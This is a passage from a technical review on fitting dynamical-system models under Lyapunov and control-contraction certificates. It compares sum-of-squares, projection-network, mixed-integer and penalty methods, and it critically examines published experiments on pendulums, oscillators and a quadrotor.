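The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so both fitted models may be stable in the whole region even though the theorem doesn't prove it. The constants also have to hold for the fitted model as well as the plant, and ‖P‖ is determined by the fit. The optimisation problem doesn't limit any of these values, so the engineer can check the grid spacing only after fitting. If the check fails, a practical remedy is to evaluate f̂ at a much denser set of states, add those with the worst violations to the grid and fit again.

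### Searching for the model and V together

If P is known, the grid constraints are linear in f̂, and the fit is as easy as with a hinge. Khosravi and Smith assume only that some quadratic V exists, and they look for P and f̂ together. The constraint then contains the product of P and f̂, so it is linear in either one when the other is fixed, but not jointly convex.

Their solution is to fit g = Pf̂ instead of f̂. The constraint becomes zᵀg(z) ≤ −‖z‖², which is linear in g and no longer contains P. To make the data term convex as well, they multiply each velocity error by P and minimise

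Σ ‖Pyᵢ − g(xᵢ)‖² + μ‖g‖²

over g and P together. The model is then f̂ = P⁻¹g. They take g from a kernel space, a set of functions built from bumps or polynomials around chosen centres. They prove that the best g is a finite combination of functions centred at the recorded states, the grid points and the origin, so a standard solver can find it. For the disc example, with 38 samples and 300 grid points, there are 682 coefficients. With 100,000 grid points, the matrix in the regularising term would have 10 billion entries.

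The substitution changes what the fit minimises. *Control-Oriented System Identification* explains that the errors should ideally be weighted by the inverse of the noise variance, but the substitution weights them by P², which is unrelated to the noise. A smaller P reduces every weighted error, so the fit favours the smallest P that the constraints allow.

In the scalar example, let g(x) = −γx and P = p, so that θ = γ/p. The constraints are γ ≥ 1 and p ≥ 1, and for the three readings the data term is 0.06p² + 0.04pγ + 0.14γ² (taking μ = 0). This term grows with both unknowns, so the solution is p = γ = 1, which gives the true value θ = 1 only by luck. If the engineer measured time in minutes instead of seconds, the same readings would give θ = 1 per minute, which is sixty times slower. With exact readings from any stable linear plant, the problem disappears because p and γ can take values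 that make γ/p correct. When noisy data contradict the certificate, however, the learned decay rate depends on the units. An engineer who knows V and a safe value of α avoids this by fixing both.

### Sum-of-squares certificates for polynomial models

For a polynomial model and a fixed polynomial V, one can impose the decrease condition at every state of a sublevel set without a grid. The condition says that

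q(x) = −∇V(x)·f̂(x) − αV(x)

is never negative where V(x) ≤ c. Since V is fixed, the coefficients of q depend linearly on those of f̂.

Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is hard in general. Ahmadi and El Khadir note that the problem is NP-hard already for polynomials of degree 4 on the whole space, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently as the number of variables grows. They use a stronger condition that a computer can check. A sum of squares of polynomials is never negative, so if

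q(x) = σ₀(x) + σ₁(x)(c − V(x)),

where σ₀ and σ₁ are sums of squares, then q is non-negative wherever V ≤ c. The identity holds for all x, so it proves the condition for the whole set at once.

Take the model f̂(x) = −θx + φx³ with V = x². Then q = (2θ − α)x² − 2φx⁴. Choosing σ₁ = ux² and σ₀ = vx² + wx⁴ with u, v and w non-negative, and comparing coefficients, gives two linear inequalities for the unknown coefficients:

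2θ ≥ α and 2θ ≥ α + 2cφ.

For the plant ẋ = −x + x³, θ and φ are both 1, and the second inequality becomes c ≤ 1 − α/2. With α = 0.2, this allows |x| up to 0.95, which is the exact limit.

With more variables, the solver looks for σ₀ and σ₁ itself. A polynomial of degree 2d is a sum of squares exactly when it equals m(x)ᵀQm(x), where m(x) lists all monomials up to degree d and Q is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding such a Q is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve. The coefficients of f̂ can be unknowns in the same program. The table gives the number of rows of Q for σ₀, with the number of linear equations in brackets.

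| State variables | Quadratic V, cubic f̂ | Quadratic V, f̂ of degree 5 | V of degree 6, cubic f̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 (15) | 10 (28) | 15 (45) |
| 6 | 28 (210) | 84 (924) | 210 (3,003) |
| 10 | 66 (1,001) | 286 (8,008) | 1,001 (43,758) |

A quadratic V therefore remains practical for considerably more state variables than a detailed one.

The method may reject a model that does satisfy the condition. A theorem by Putinar guarantees that the identity exists for sums of squares of high enough degree if q is strictly positive on a bounded set (with a mild condition on how the set is described). But the theorem doesn't specify the degree needed, and it doesn't strictly apply to a decrease condition because q is zero at the equilibrium. In one dimension, the identity often exists whenever the inequality holds. This is true of the constraints Ahmadi and El Khadir used to keep the epidemic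 model inside the unit square, where each edge gave a cubic polynomial in one variable that must not be negative between 0 and 1.

They also proved that, over any finite time, a polynomial field can follow the trajectories of a smooth field as closely as desired while satisfying a constraint that the smooth field satisfies, such as keeping a convex set invariant. The proof covers each of their six kinds of side information separately, under some conditions, but a Lyapunov decrease is not one of the six. Following the trajectories closely may also require a very accurate approximation of the velocities, because the trajectory error can be up to 1 + LTe^(LT) times the velocity error when L is at least 1. Here L bounds how fast the field varies and T is the time horizon. For L = 1 and T = 5, this factor is 743.

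### A network that cannot violate the condition

Manek and Kolter build the condition into a neural network. Let h(x) be the output of an ordinary network. Their model is

f̂(x) = h(x) − [max(0, ∇V(x)·h(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖²] ∇V(x).

The last term is the same projection that corrects a finished estimate, but here it is part of the model while h is trained. Where h already satisfies the decrease condition, f̂ equals h, and elsewhere ∇V·f̂ equals −αV.

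The formula fails wherever ∇V is zero, so V must have no flat point except the equilibrium. Manek and Kolter learn V together with h and ensure this property through the design of the network. They start with an input-convex network, whose output c(x) is a convex function of its input. Each layer adds up the outputs of the previous layer with non-negative weights, adds a linear function of x and applies a convex function that never decreases. All of these operations preserve convexity. They then set

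V(x) = σ(c(x) − c(0)) + δ‖x‖²,

where σ is zero for negative inputs, curves upwards smoothly and then becomes a straight line, and δ is a small positive number. V is zero at the origin, at least δ‖x‖² elsewhere, and convex, so its only flat point is the origin.

The stability proof is short. The decrease condition gives V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))e^(−αt) along every trajectory of the model. V also lies between δ‖x‖² and K‖x‖² for some constant K, because σ makes it quadratic near the origin and the network grows only linearly far away. Combining the two gives

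‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(K/δ) ‖x(0)‖ e^(−αt/2).

The model therefore converges to the origin from every state, whatever the weights of the networks.

Some details need care in practice.

- If h(0) is not zero, the model's speed does not fall to zero near the equilibrium, and its direction changes abruptly there. Subtracting h(0) from h removes the problem.
- Where the projection is active, the component of f̂ along ∇V is −αV/‖∇V‖, whatever h is. A data point at such a state therefore can't correct h in that direction. With V fixed, it helps to fit h without the projection first.
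- A convex V suits only some plants. Manek and Kolter offer the option of bending the state space with an invertible function F before computing c. But they add δ‖x‖² in the original coordinates, where its slope can cancel that of the bent function and create a new flat point. Adding δ‖F(x) − F(0)‖² instead avoids this if the Jacobian of F is invertible everywhere.

One test of the model used a damped eight-link pendulum, which has 16 state variables. A simulation supplied pairs of states and velocities as training data. Over 1,000 time steps, the prediction error of an ordinary network kept growing. The stable network's error also grew at first but then fell, because the model and the simulated pendulum both came to rest. This test suits the method well because it measures long predictions in a system that ends at a known state. It doesn't show how the network performs with few or noisy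 data. The stability guarantee also covers the whole state space, which is more than the engineer knows about a plant with a limited region of attraction.

### From an equilibrium to an invariant set

Some plants settle into a steady oscillation, and others enter a safe set and keep moving inside it. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets*, extended the projection network to such plants. Their model computes a velocity in five steps:

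1. Map the state x to z = φ(x), where φ is an invertible neural network. The purpose is to turn a set of unknown shape into a simple one, such as a ball or a circle.
2. Compute a velocity for z with an ordinary network.
3. Outside the simple set, project this velocity so that V falls. V now compares z with the nearest point of the set and is zero on the set itself.
4. On the edge of the set, correct the velocity so that the state cannot leave. For a ball the velocity must point inwards, and for a circle it must run along the circle.
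5. Convert the result into a velocity for x.

Step 3 makes trajectories approach the set, but without step 4 they could enter it and then leave. An engineer who already knows the set can leave out φ. If the engineer knows only that trajectories never leave the set, step 4 is enough.

The formula for the last step is wrong as printed unless φ is linear, because it applies φ⁻¹ to the velocity as if the velocity were a state. For example, if φ(x) = x + 1, then φ⁻¹(0) = −1, so x would move at speed 1 at an equilibrium in z, where the velocity is zero. The correct conversion multiplies the velocity by the inverse of the Jacobian of φ, which gives zero in this example.

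For oscillations in the plane, the guarantee always has at least one exception, because any closed orbit encloses an equilibrium, and a state that starts exactly there never reaches the orbit. In the simple coordinates, this exception is the centre of the circle, which has no single nearest point on the circle.

### Equations that an engineer can read

*Learning interpretable and stable dynamical models via mixed-integer Lyapunov-constrained optimization* looks for short formulas for both f̂ and V, whereas the methods above produce either a long list of coefficients or a neural network. Each formula is a sum of terms from a list of candidates, such as x₁, x₂² or sin(x₁). Every candidate has a coefficient and a switch that is either 0 or 1, and the coefficient must be zero when the switch is 0. The method minimises the average velocity error plus 0.005 for every term it uses. V must be positive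 and satisfy the decrease condition at every recorded state except the equilibrium.

The switches make this a mixed-integer problem, and the products of coefficients of f̂ and V make it non-convex. Commercial solvers can still find the global optimum of small problems by splitting the search space and discarding parts that cannot contain it. Given one noise-free pendulum trajectory of 400 samples and ten candidate terms, the solver found the true equations and the energy in 2.7 seconds.

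That success depended on allowing V enough terms, because the constraint excludes the true model if V is too simple for the plant. The pendulum's energy has three terms: a constant, a cosine and a squared velocity. When V was limited to one term, no solution existed, and when it was limited to two, the solver returned the wrong equations.

The decrease condition in this formulation requires a decay rate of at least 0.00001. Even the true pendulum violates this at the end of each swing, when its energy stops falling. The energy presumably met the condition in the experiment because no sample fell close enough to one of these moments, so denser sampling could exclude the correct answer. The printed requirement that V be at least a multiple of ‖x‖ is also too strong near the equilibrium, where a smooth V grows like ‖x‖², so the intended bound is probably a multiple of ‖x‖².

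The conditions apply only at the recorded states, so they leave gaps like those of a coarse grid, and the gaps are largest where data are missing. Short formulas make the result easier to check because a global optimiser can search the whole region for the largest value of ∇V·f̂. If ∇V·f̂ is negative everywhere there except at the equilibrium, the model is stable in every bounded sublevel set of V inside the region, though the plant may still differ from the model. Fixing V in advance also allows constraints at unrecorded states and turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which is usually much easier to solve.

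### Penalties and exact conditions compared

Few experiments compare a soft and a hard version of the same prior. *Control-Oriented System Identification* compares them on a damped pendulum, using 10,000 pairs of states and velocities from the true equations. Both versions learn a convex V together with the dynamics. The hard version uses the projection of Manek and Kolter, and the soft version adds a hinge penalty at the recorded states. After 2,000 training steps, both predicted a stable trajectory, but the hard version followed the true trajectory more closely.

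This is weak evidence for the projection because it comes from one plotted example without error figures, and the example uses 10,000 exact pairs rather than scarce, noisy data. The penalty also has the wrong form. It uses V(f̂(x)) − V(x), which makes sense if f̂ predicts the next state, but here f̂ predicts a velocity. With V = x², it penalises the stable model ẋ = −2x but not the unstable model ẋ = 0.5x. If the code follows the formula, the experiment compares the projection with a penalty that doesn't measure stability.

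In *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs*, Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026) ran a much more careful comparison, but of a different prior. They assumed that the engineer knows where the equilibria are, and used no Lyapunov function. Their test system is a model of two competing species with four equilibria: both species extinct, either one surviving alone, and an unstable state in which they coexist.

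The last layer of their network is linear, so requiring f̂ to be zero at a point gives a linear equation for that layer's weights. They split these weights into a part that the equations determine and a part that has no effect on the velocities at the equilibria. Training can change the second part and the earlier layers freely, and f̂ remains zero at all four equilibria. They compared this network with an unconstrained one and with one penalised for squared velocity at the equilibria, using validation data to choose the penalty's weight. The table gives the velocity errors in thousandths, as geometric means over ten runs, for the whole domain and for the region within 0.25 of an equilibrium.

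| Samples | Whole domain: no prior | Penalty | Exact | Near equilibria: no prior | Penalty | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.58 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| 50,000 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.58 | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

The penalty changed the error over the whole domain by less than 20% at every sample size. With 200 samples, all the methods were about equal by this measure, given that errors typically varied by a factor of two or more between runs. With 1,000 or more samples, the exact version was the most accurate in all ten runs. Near the equilibria, it was more accurate at every sample size.

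The unconstrained network can represent everything that the constrained one can, and the true field makes the penalty zero, so the range of available models does not explain these results. Pacifico and colleagues attribute the difference to the training. In a separate test with 50,000 samples and a fixed number of training steps, penalties with weights from 1 to 50 raised the error over the whole domain to between 1.7 and 8.7 times that of the unconstrained network. A penalty can therefore increase the error even when the prior is correct, because it makes the optimisation harder.

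They also trained the networks on trajectories, 80 per run with 101 states each. Very few of these states were near the unstable equilibrium at the origin, because trajectories move away from it. The unconstrained network had no equilibrium near the origin in any of ten runs. The penalised network had one there, but in nine runs it was of the wrong type, for example attracting in a direction in which the true equilibrium repels. The exact network's equilibrium was of the right type in every run.

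None of these data contained noise. The unconstrained network's error levelled off at about 0.003 in a domain where velocities exceed 30, and noise in the velocities would probably hide differences of this size. The regression samples also covered the whole domain evenly, whereas a few recorded trajectories leave most of it empty. The row with 200 samples is the most relevant to learning from few noisy trajectories, and there the exact condition helped only near the equilibria.

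The results also don't carry over directly to a Lyapunov function, because known equilibria give equations at a few points, while a certificate gives inequalities throughout a region. Only the equilibrium that every certificate contains carries over, and the experiments support imposing f̂(0) = 0 exactly.

Building a property exactly into a model does not always make it more accurate. *Control-Oriented System Identification* compares an ordinary neural network with two that must be monotone, using voltages in a power grid that is itself monotone. The ordinary network had the lowest mean squared error, 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ and 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the monotone networks, which were also harder to train.

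### Choosing between the options

Sum-of-squares constraints are the best choice when the plant has few state variables, the model is polynomial and V is known. The fit remains convex, and the result includes a proof that the certificate holds for the model on the whole sublevel set. Because the proof is about the model, it is relevant to the plant only to the extent that V is.

If the model is a kernel method or a neural network and V is known, constraints or a hinge penalty at many states are easier to set up, and the engineer can add states wherever a later check finds a violation. A dense check can then become a proof through the grid theorem, at least in two or three dimensions. Higher dimensions require too many points, so the projection network is the more practical way to get a guarantee, since it takes only one extra gradient per state. It is the natural choice if there is good reason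 to believe that every state returns to the same equilibrium. For a plant that is stable only locally, the engineer can apply the projection with a known V inside the sublevel set and leave the rest of the field free, but the velocity may then jump at the boundary.

Mixed-integer fitting is worth the computing time when someone has to inspect the equations and a short list of candidate terms probably contains the right ones. Searching for V at the same time makes sense only if no energy argument or separate experiment can supply V.

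The advantage of a soft penalty over all of these methods is that strong data can override a slightly wrong certificate, whereas a hard condition forces the certificate's error into the model.

Another option is to fit the data first, then make the smallest correction that restores the property. *Control-Oriented System Identification* recommends this for linear models, because imposing the property from the start can distort the fit in ways that are hard to control. Its example is an electrical circuit that can never give out more energy than it has received and stored. A model fitted to slightly noisy data matched the measurements to 95.8% but lacked this property. Changing two output coefficients by about 1% of their combined size restored it.

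## How much the certificate improves models fitted to few data

To measure what a certificate adds, one would fit the same kind of model to the same recordings with and without it. Published experiments rarely keep everything else equal. In some, the certificate also determines where new recordings start. In others, the model fitted without it has a separate disadvantage, so the reported gains may not be due to the certificate alone.

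### Better data or a better fit

Mehrjou and colleagues tested their method on the reversed Van der Pol oscillator and on an inverted pendulum with a weak motor, which can hold the pendulum still only within about 35 degrees of upright. They recorded 100 trajectories for each fit, with measurement noise of 0.05, and compared three procedures:

- Blind sampling draws the starting states uniformly from a rectangle around the equilibrium.
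- Guided sampling draws them from the gap just outside the current estimate of the region of attraction.
- The third procedure combines guided sampling with the Lyapunov penalty.

The table gives the mean squared velocity error inside the true region of attraction, relative to blind sampling.

| System | Blind sampling | Guided sampling | Guided sampling and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1 ± 0.37 | 0.67 ± 0.21 | 0.33 ± 0.09 |
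| Inverted pendulum | 1 ± 0.53 | 0.72 ± 0.42 | 0.59 ± 0.16 |

Guided sampling alone reduced the error by about 30% on both systems. The oscillator's region of attraction fills only about 64% of the smallest rectangle that encloses it, so if blind sampling used that rectangle, more than a third of its trajectories would start outside the region, where the error is not counted.

The penalty then halved the remaining error on the oscillator, from 0.67 to 0.33, but reduced it by only 18% on the pendulum. Since these are squared errors, the typical velocity error fell by 30% on the oscillator and 10% on the pendulum.

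The pendulum result could be chance. The interval for guided sampling, 0.30 to 1.14, contains the interval for the penalised fit, 0.43 to 0.75. Mehrjou and colleagues do not state how many runs they averaged or what the ± stands for. If it is the standard deviation between runs, the oscillator's difference would reach two standard errors with two runs of each procedure, but the pendulum's would need 48. The penalty had a clearer effect on the pendulum's spread, which fell from 0.42 to 0.16. The spread may matter more to an engineer than the average, because an engineer usually has one set of recordings and fits one model.

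The experiment does not test blind sampling combined with the penalty, which would be the relevant case for someone who has a few old recordings and cannot choose new starting states. The penalty might help more there, because such recordings leave larger gaps, but these figures do not show whether it does. The penalised fit also indirectly used the plant's velocities at the grid points, which are not included in the count of 100 trajectories.

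A hundred trajectories is also a lot of data for a system with two state variables. If each has 50 readings, the length used for labelling the starts, they contain 5,000 readings. In a separate test on the oscillator, Mehrjou and colleagues kept 30% of the trajectories and halved their length, which leaves about 750 readings. The fit preserved the stability of the equilibrium only with the penalty. They show this in plots but give no error figures.

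However, the function V in this test came from the larger experiment, so the penalty drew on information from nearly seven times as many readings as the fit used. The test reasonably represents a case where an engineer already has V from an energy argument or earlier work on the plant, but it is not evidence that 750 readings are enough to learn both the certificate and the model.

### A known region and 38 samples

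Khosravi and Smith used far less data. In their first example, where the known part of the region of attraction is a disc of radius 1.5, they took 19 samples from each of two trajectories. The noise was about 3% of the signal for the states and 5% for the velocities.

The model explained 91.4% of the variation in the true velocities over the disc (R²) with the region prior and 73.7% without it. The prior reduced the unexplained share from 26.3% to 8.6%, so the squared error fell by a factor of three. In an earlier version of the paper, Khosravi and Smith use the same example with different noise and measure the fit on the unit square. They report an R² of 93.6% with the prior and 80.4% without it, so the squared error again fell by a factor of three.

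This exceeds one half, the limit for an inequality at a single state, as expected when 300 inequalities constrain the same coefficients.

The comparison was not quite fair to the model without the region prior. Khosravi and Smith still required that model to be stable at the equilibrium, but they fixed the matrix P at the identity, which forces the distance from the equilibrium to shrink at a rate of at least 1 in every direction close to it. The true plant does not meet this condition if we correct the probable sign error in its printed equations, because states in some directions move away at a rate of 3.5 before they spiral in. The fit with the region prior could choose P, and a suitable P exists, so only the fit without the prior had to satisfy a condition that is false for the true plant.

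The false condition probably explains only a small part of the gap. Changing the plant's linear part just enough to satisfy the condition would leave about 4% of the variation unexplained if the change applied across the whole disc, compared with 26.3% for the fit without the region prior.

Khosravi and Smith also simulated both models from three starting states. From the first, inside the disc, both converged, but the model with the prior stayed closer to the true path. From the second, also inside the disc, the model without the prior diverged. The third was outside the true region of attraction, where the plant diverges. The model with the prior also diverged, but the model without it converged to the equilibrium. The prior imposes no condition there, so the improvement must have come from better coefficients. Three chosen starts and one sample of noise per version give only weak support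 for a general claim.

Their second example is a model of a biological system with four state variables and several stable states. They started it from 20 points near one of those states and used 80% of the trajectories for fitting, about 416 samples. They repeated this experiment more times than the first, 50 at each noise level. Their method predicted the remaining trajectories better than two robotics methods, the Gaussian mixtures of Khansari-Zadeh and Billard and the contracting vector fields of Sindhwani and colleagues. The errors of those two methods did not fall as the noise fell.

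Both robotics methods produce models that are stable everywhere, but this plant is not, so their errors include a bias that better data cannot remove. The example is good evidence against imposing global stability on a plant that lacks it. It cannot show how much a correct local stability prior adds, because the same kernel model was not fitted without that prior.

### A certificate for systems with a control input

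The largest experiment concerns a related certificate. A robot's model usually has a control input u, as in

ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u,

where the matrix B(x) determines how the input acts on the state. A flying robot does not return to rest by itself, so a Lyapunov function for the uncontrolled system would be the wrong prior. What an engineer can often assume is that some controller could keep the robot on a planned path.

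Singh and colleagues call this property stabilisability. A system is exponentially stabilisable in a region if, for every trajectory x*(t) of the system that stays in the region, there is a feedback controller under which

‖x(t) − x*(t)‖ ≤ C‖x(0) − x*(0)‖e^(−κt)

for some constant C and a rate κ > 0. If the plant has this property, a learned model without it must be wrong.

The certificate for stabilisability is a control contraction metric, which gives each state x a symmetric positive definite matrix M(x). Under this metric, a small displacement δ between two neighbouring trajectories has squared length δᵀM(x)δ. The metric is valid if, for every state, input and displacement, some small change in the input makes this squared length fall at a relative rate of at least 2κ. This is the same decrease condition as before, applied to the distance between neighbouring trajectories instead of the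 distance from an equilibrium.

If changing the input affects the length of a displacement at all, a large enough change can make that length shrink as fast as the condition requires. The condition therefore restricts only displacements with δᵀM(x)B(x) = 0, whose length the input does not immediately affect.

For example, take κ = 0.1 and the model

ẋ₁ = 0.9x₁ + sx₂, ẋ₂ = u.

The input can correct x₁ only through x₂, so the coupling s must be nonzero. Let M be a constant matrix with rows (p, q) and (q, r). The input has no immediate effect on displacements with δ₂ = −(q/r)δ₁. For these displacements, δ₁ changes at the rate (0.9 − sq/r)δ₁, and the condition becomes sq/r ≥ 1.

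With s = 1, this allows q = r, and the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M can be as low as about 6. With s = 0.1, q must be at least 10r, and the ratio is at least about 400. Singh and colleagues note that the squared tracking error under disturbances is proportional to this ratio, so their fit includes a term that favours metrics whose eigenvalues are close together. This discourages models with a coupling too small for any practical controller to exploit.

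The algorithm searches for the model and the metric together. As with a Lyapunov function, the stability condition is convex in either one when the other is fixed, so the algorithm alternates between them. It imposes the condition only at sampled states and tolerates small violations.

### Flying a simulated quadrotor

Singh and colleagues first tested this on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. It has six state variables (two for position, two for velocity, the roll angle and the roll rate) and two inputs, the thrusts of its motors. The training data contained 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 noise-free samples of the state, the input and the exact time derivative of the state. The model of f had 96 coefficients for each state variable, so 100 samples barely determined it.

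They fitted the same model three ways: without a ridge penalty on f, with a ridge penalty of weight 10⁻⁴, and with the certificate. They imposed the metric's condition at 2,426 states, most of which had no measured velocity when the training set was small.

The control test used 120 starting states, between 4 and 12 metres from the target. From each one, a planner used the learned model to compute a flight path to a stable hover. A linear-quadratic regulator, also designed from the learned model, then controlled a quadrotor simulated with the true dynamics to follow this path. All three models used the same type of regulator, so the result depends on the model rather than on a special controller derived from the metric.

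With 100 samples, tracking error stayed bounded on all 120 flights when the model was fitted with the certificate, while the models fitted without it lost control on many flights. The ridge model still lost control on some flights at 250 samples, and the model without a ridge penalty did so even at 1,000. The certificate model had the lowest tracking error at every sample size, with the largest difference at 100 and 250 samples.

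The ridge comparison has two weaknesses. Singh and colleagues used the same ridge weight at every sample size and did not tune it on flights, so another weight might have worked better. The certificate model also differs from the ridge model in more than the certificate. Its training algorithm penalises changes in the coefficients between rounds instead of their size, so the pull towards zero fades over the rounds. At 100 samples, the certificate model's training error was 0.012, between 0.001 for the model without a ridge penalty and 0.125 for the ridge model. Both other models lost control, so a milder ridge penalty alone seems unlikely to explain the certificate model's result, but nobody tested this.

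### Why the validation error misled

Engineers normally choose a ridge weight by its error on validation data, which are samples not used in the fit. Singh and colleagues did this with 2,000 samples. At every training set size, a weight of zero gave the lowest validation error, but models fitted with that weight later lost control. The table gives the average validation error in velocity.

| Training samples | No ridge penalty | Ridge penalty | Certificate |
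|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.380 | 0.342 |
| 250 | 0.088 | 0.243 | 0.223 |
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 0.178 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.146 | 0.138 |

By this measure, the model without a ridge penalty was 2.5 to 4.8 times as accurate as the certificate model. The ridge and certificate models were nearly equally accurate, although with 100 samples one lost control on many flights and the other on none.

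A likely reason is that a controller depends on the slopes of the vector field as well as its values. Suppose the plant is ẋ = x + u and there are two models of it:

A: ẋ = x + 0.05 sin(40x) + u
B: ẋ = 0.8x + u.

For x between −1 and 1, the root mean squared velocity error is 0.036 for A and 0.115 for B, so A does better in validation. The next task is to design the controller that holds the state at π/40, about 0.079, with the least control effort.

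At this state, model A has a slope of 1 − 2 = −1. Under A, deviations would die out by themselves, so the stabilising controller that uses the least control effort applies no feedback. On the plant, deviations then grow as e^t. Model B has three times A's validation error, but it gives a usable controller. Its slope is 0.8, and the least-effort controller that stabilises it applies a feedback of −1.6 times the deviation. With this controller, the plant settles about 0.03 from the target.

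The condition for a contraction metric contains the derivatives of f̂, so it directly limits errors in them, but only in equations that the input does not enter, and it would not have excluded model A. An ordinary Lyapunov decrease condition contains only the value of f̂ at each state. The quadrotor results may therefore overstate how much a Lyapunov penalty would help a controller.

Held-out flights also test the model only in states that the recordings cover. A planner, however, searches for the flight that best meets its objective according to the model. It may find one that passes through states where an error in the model makes a manoeuvre look better than it is.

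Holding out more samples does not fix either problem. A better test uses the model for its intended purpose, by simulating long trajectories from starting points away from the recordings or, where it is safe, by running the controller on the plant. Even a long simulation tests the model only along the paths it covers. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, every flight that used the planned inputs alone crashed, so all three models needed feedback.

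### The same test with a real quadrotor

The hardware test used a small quadrotor that flew in a vertical plane. An autopilot handled the fast control of thrust and rotation rates, and a separate controller based on known physics kept the vehicle in the plane, so the learned model only had to describe motion within the plane, again with six state variables.

The training flights lasted about two minutes in total and consisted of circles of radius 1 metre at three speeds, and two swoops close to the floor, where the air flow disturbs the vehicle. Singh and colleagues estimated the velocities of the state by finite differences and a moving average, and selected 150 or 1,000 samples for fitting. The task was to fly a figure of eight in 30 seconds, with the fastest part in the middle.

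With the ridge model fitted to 150 samples, the quadrotor lost control as it accelerated into the fast part and crashed after 14 seconds, about 1.6 metres from the planned path. With the certificate, the quadrotor completed the figure. It grazed the floor once, where the plan left a margin of 15 centimetres, and recovered. The table gives distances from the planned path in metres. For the models fitted to 150 samples, it covers only the 14 seconds before the crash.

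| Samples | Prior | Root mean squared error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Ridge | 0.429 | 1.623 |
| 150 | Certificate | 0.213 | 0.570 |
| 1,000 | Ridge | 0.148 | 0.308 |
| 1,000 | Certificate | 0.165 | 0.446 |

With 1,000 samples, the certificate no longer improved accuracy. The ridge model's error was slightly lower, a difference that Singh and colleagues attribute to noise. More data helped the ridge model more than adding the certificate did. Its error with 1,000 samples was about 30% lower than the certificate model's error with 150.

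Validation error was again a poor guide to when to stop training. As the algorithm removed violations of the metric's condition, the error on held-out flight data rose from about 4.56 to 4.73. Stopping at the lowest validation error would have ended training before the certificate took full effect.

The 150 samples contain more information than 150 isolated measurements would, because each velocity estimate came from several neighbouring readings in a recording made at 250 readings per second. The fit with the certificate also imposed its condition at 3,100 states, many of them from the recorded flights. It therefore used information about which states the quadrotor had visited, even where it did not use the measured velocity. The ridge fit could not use this information. This is an advantage for an engineer, because a recording already contains such states, but it makes the two data sets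 less equal than their sizes suggest.

This is still the most persuasive of the three studies, because the noise was real and the failure was a crash rather than a larger average error. However, it covers only one vehicle, one figure and one training set of each size.

### A hundred state variables, but few unknowns

In Jena and colleagues' 100-variable temperature simulation, the model with a Lyapunov function had about a hundredth of the plain transformer's average error. But training data were plentiful, and the versions of the system differed only in their diffusion coefficient. The model had to work out only that number from the 256 transitions it received for a new version, whereas the quadrotor model had to work out hundreds of unknown numbers.

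The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret. If the transitions are 0.001 time units apart, as in the simulation, the required fall of 5% per step eventually forces the predicted distance from equilibrium to shrink more than 20 times as fast as the slowest part of the true temperature pattern. The predictions may then reach zero much too early and still have a small average error over a long run, because the true temperature also ends at zero. The root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 0.249, four times the average error. This would fit a model that is poor at first and accurate once the temperature has settled at zero.

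Jena and colleagues tested the effect of scarce data more directly on their smaller systems. They fitted one of the alternatives, a linear model with a stability constraint, only to the short list of transitions from the plant being modelled. On the epidemic model with eight state variables, its average error was 1.049, compared with 0.022 for the transformer without a Lyapunov function. On the double pendulum, the errors were 0.17 and 0.039. Both plants are nonlinear, and the stability guarantee did not make up for using a linear model.

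How large the benefit looks also depends on which method LILAD is compared with. On the double pendulum, its error was less than a third of the plain transformer's, but half that of another method without a Lyapunov function. That method adapts a neural network to each new plant with a step of gradient descent.

### At what data sizes and dimensions

For plants with a limited region of attraction, the evidence that an ordinary Lyapunov certificate improves accuracy comes from simulations with two state variables. The improvement is convincing on the Van der Pol oscillator and in Khosravi and Smith's first example, but uncertain on the inverted pendulum. The four-variable example lacks the comparison needed to show an improvement. For control contraction metrics, the evidence extends to systems with six state variables and to a real vehicle.

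The number of samples matters less than how well they determine the model. The quadrotor model had 96 coefficients per equation. With 100 to 250 samples (1 to 2.6 per coefficient), control succeeded with the certificate and failed without it. At about ten samples per coefficient, the certificate no longer helped on the real vehicle. In Ahmadi and El Khadir's epidemic example, side information also stopped helping once three trajectories were available and the polynomial degree was right. A flexible model fitted to noisy data may need the certificate even at higher ratios of samples to coefficients, so the ratio is a rough guide at best.

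Higher dimensions are also computationally difficult, and Singh and colleagues name the metric's matrix inequalities as by far the largest obstacle. They kept the computation manageable by imposing the inequalities at fewer than 400 of the 2,426 states at a time, adding the states with the worst violations and dropping those that satisfied the inequalities comfortably. For more state variables, they expect to need gradient descent on a metric of the form LLᵀ, which is always positive semidefinite. This would allow neural networks, but the fit would no longer consist of convex problems.

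An engineer can check whether a data set is small enough for the certificate to matter by leaving out one trajectory at a time, refitting the model with and without the certificate, and comparing the predicted velocities at states throughout the certified region. If the refits without the certificate agree closely and satisfy the decrease condition, the data already determine the model there and the certificate will change little. If they disagree widely and the refits with the certificate agree more closely, the certificate is reducing the variance. The refits can agree and still be inaccurate, because a false certificate can pull them all towards the same wrong answer.

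## When the certificate is wrong or hides a bad model

Suppose the plant is ẋ = 0.2x, which moves away from its equilibrium, but the engineer believes that it returns to rest. With V = x² and α = 1, the decrease condition becomes 2x·f̂(x) ≤ −x², and the permitted velocity closest to the true one at every state is −0.5x. A constrained fit to plentiful data is therefore ẋ = −0.5x, and neither more data nor a more flexible model would change it. The fitted model predicts that deviations from equilibrium halve every 1.4 time units, when they actually double every 3.5.

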